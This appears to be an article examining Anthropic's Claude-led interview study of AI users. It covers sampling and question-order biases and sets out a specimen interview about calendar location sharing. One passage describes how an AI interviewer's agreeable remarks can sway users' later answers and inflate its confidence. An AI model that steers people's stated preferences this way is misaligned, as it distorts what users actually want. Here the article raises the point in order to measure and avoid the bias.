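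Everyone got the same core questions, including "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" They were also asked whether AI had taken a step towards that vision and how its development could go against their values. Claude wrote follow-up questions based on the replies, then sorted each interview by the person's main hope and any concerns they raised. The most common hope was to do better work (18.8 per cent), and the most common concern was unreliability (26.7 per cent), while 13.1 per cent were worried about surveillance and privacy.

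The follow-up questions changed people's answers. Many started with productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible, they talked about time with their families. Anthropic treats the second answer as the underlying wish. It may be, but asking why someone wants to work faster implies that they should have a deeper reason. Someone who simply enjoys their job might come up with a more admirable one. Leaving out that follow-up for a random group would show how many people it moves from one category to another.

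Using Claude to sort the interviews is probably less of a problem for the totals. Geiecke and Jaravel found that the correlation between a language model's labels and human labels was 84 per cent as high as the correlation between different humans' labels. Individual labels can be more speculative. For example, in a separate analysis of the interviews, Anthropic had Claude infer people's occupations from passing remarks. Claude also picked out representative quotations, so anything it tends to miss could affect the questions, categories and examples.

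### Who took part, and who was asking

Anthropic acknowledges that its participants were active users who had found AI valuable enough to keep using it, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. Both limits may have led people to focus on the positive, and on tensions between their hopes and fears.

The company replies that the interview's structure can't explain everything. People who raised a benefit were more likely than others to raise the matching harm, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0 depending on the pair. If the order of the questions were the cause, it should have affected every pair about equally. This is a fair defence of the differences between pairs, but it doesn't defend the overall levels, such as the 67 per cent of participants with a positive view of AI.

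Having 80,508 participants doesn't correct for self-selection either. Suppose 30 per cent of users are guarded about privacy and accept the invitation half as often as everyone else. They will then make up only 18 per cent of participants (0.15 / 0.85). The margin of error from chance would be under 0.3 percentage points, but the estimate would be 12 points too low. This kind of bias seems likely with privacy, because people had to share a conversation with the company to be counted.

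Anthropic also ran a representative survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48 per cent included curing disease. In the interviews, only 9.4 per cent of people mainly hoped that AI would solve society's problems, a category that includes disease. But interviewees were asked what AI could do "for you", had no list to choose from and had only one hope each counted, so it would be wrong to attribute the gap to self-selection.

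Participants were also telling a company's product what they thought of products like it, so some may have been polite or wanted to sound like sensible users. Anthropic acknowledged that knowing the interviewer was an AI could have changed people's answers in the earlier test on professionals, and warned that self-reports can differ from behaviour. In that test, 65 per cent of people said that AI mainly worked alongside them rather than doing tasks for them, but only 47 per cent of tasks in a sample of Claude conversations fit that description. The two samples contained different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

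The instructions for planning those earlier interviews included the company's hypotheses about each group. This is a risk because any interviewer who knows what the researchers expect may steer the conversation towards it.

A student in Japan who took part in the large study described the worry better than any of the listed limits. When discussing who draws the line between their own thinking and Claude's, the student told the interviewer that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

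### What agreement does to the answers

None of the studies above compared an agreeable AI interviewer with a neutral one, so they can't show how much an interviewer's agreement changes people's answers. A rough calculation shows why this effect matters. Suppose again that the calendar user has a 30 per cent chance of being guarded, and answers "private" to two similar questions. If the answers are independent, they raise that probability to 96 per cent.

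But suppose the assistant responds to the first answer with "That makes sense, your privacy is important", and half of the users who would have switched to "share" the second time say "private" again instead. The two answers then justify only 84 per cent confidence. An assistant that ignores the effect of its own remark will be overconfident, most often with users who have no firm view.

The easiest precaution is to acknowledge an answer without judging it, and "Thanks" is enough. A developer can measure the effect of a warmer reply by giving it to some users at random. To test whether whole interviews change people's minds, the developer could interview a random half of a group and later give everyone the same plain form, written by a person. This is close to the check in the GATE study, but it needs several hundred people in each half and questions about something they care about.

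### A specimen interview about the calendar

The interview below is for a user whose location setting would be hard to undo. People wrote and piloted every question except the second, which the model writes. "Tried" means researchers have used the step in interviews led by a language model, but only as part of a whole interview, so its individual effect is unknown. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from other settings, such as surveys and laboratory experiments.

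1. The assistant asks, "Could you tell me about the last time an app asked for your location, and what you did?" The user says that a weather app asked last month, and they allowed it only while the app was open. *Tried.* This asks for a real event and doesn't suggest an answer.

2. The assistant asks, "What made you choose that?" The user didn't like the idea of the app running all day. *Tried.* The assistant says "Thanks" and avoids summing up the answer as a concern about privacy, which the user hasn't mentioned.

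3. The assistant describes both options in the words of the rewritten question from earlier, but leaves out the amount of typing. It then asks, "How many minutes of typing a week would make these equally good? You can also say that you have no view or don't want to put a number on it." The user says 15. *Borrowed.* The assistant hasn't yet mentioned that the real figure is 20, because it could act as an anchor.

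4. The assistant asks, "If I asked you again in a month, what is the lowest number you might give?" The user says 5. *Borrowed.*

5. The assistant asks, "And the highest?" The user says 30. *Borrowed.* The real figure is inside this range, so the assistant can't yet tell which setting the user would prefer.

6. The assistant says, "For you, the typing would take about 20 minutes a week." It describes both options again and asks, "Which would you prefer, or are they about equal, or do you have no view?" The user would rather type. *Borrowed.* This conflicts with the 15 minutes in step 3, which implied that 20 would be too many.

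7. The assistant asks, "What do you expect to happen with each setting?" The user thinks that if the calendar fills itself in, their manager will be able to see where they are. *Borrowed.*

8. The assistant explains, "Your manager would see the same calendar either way. Only the company that runs it would get your location." It repeats the question from step 6 with the options in the opposite order. The user now wants the calendar to fill itself in. *Borrowed.* The correction is factual, but it could still sound like encouragement to share, which is why a person should write it.

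9. The assistant asks, "Is there anything that matters to you here that I haven't asked about?" The user says that a former partner still knows the password to the account. *Tried.* Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewer also asks about further topics before it finishes.

10. The assistant asks, "If a similar setting comes up, what should I go by? Please use your own words." The user writes, "Sharing is fine if I get something for it and nobody I know can see where I am." *Partly tried.* In the moral graph study, GPT-4 wrote the summary and people edited it. Here the user writes it, which keeps out the model's wording. But the paragraphs people wrote in the GATE study were often poor guides to their later decisions, so the assistant should use this sentence to decide what to ask next time and not as a rule.

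The assistant keeps the data on the phone for now, suggests changing the password, and offers to ask again afterward. Calculating information gain would never have led it to ask about the password, because the possibilities it was choosing between didn't include a former partner.
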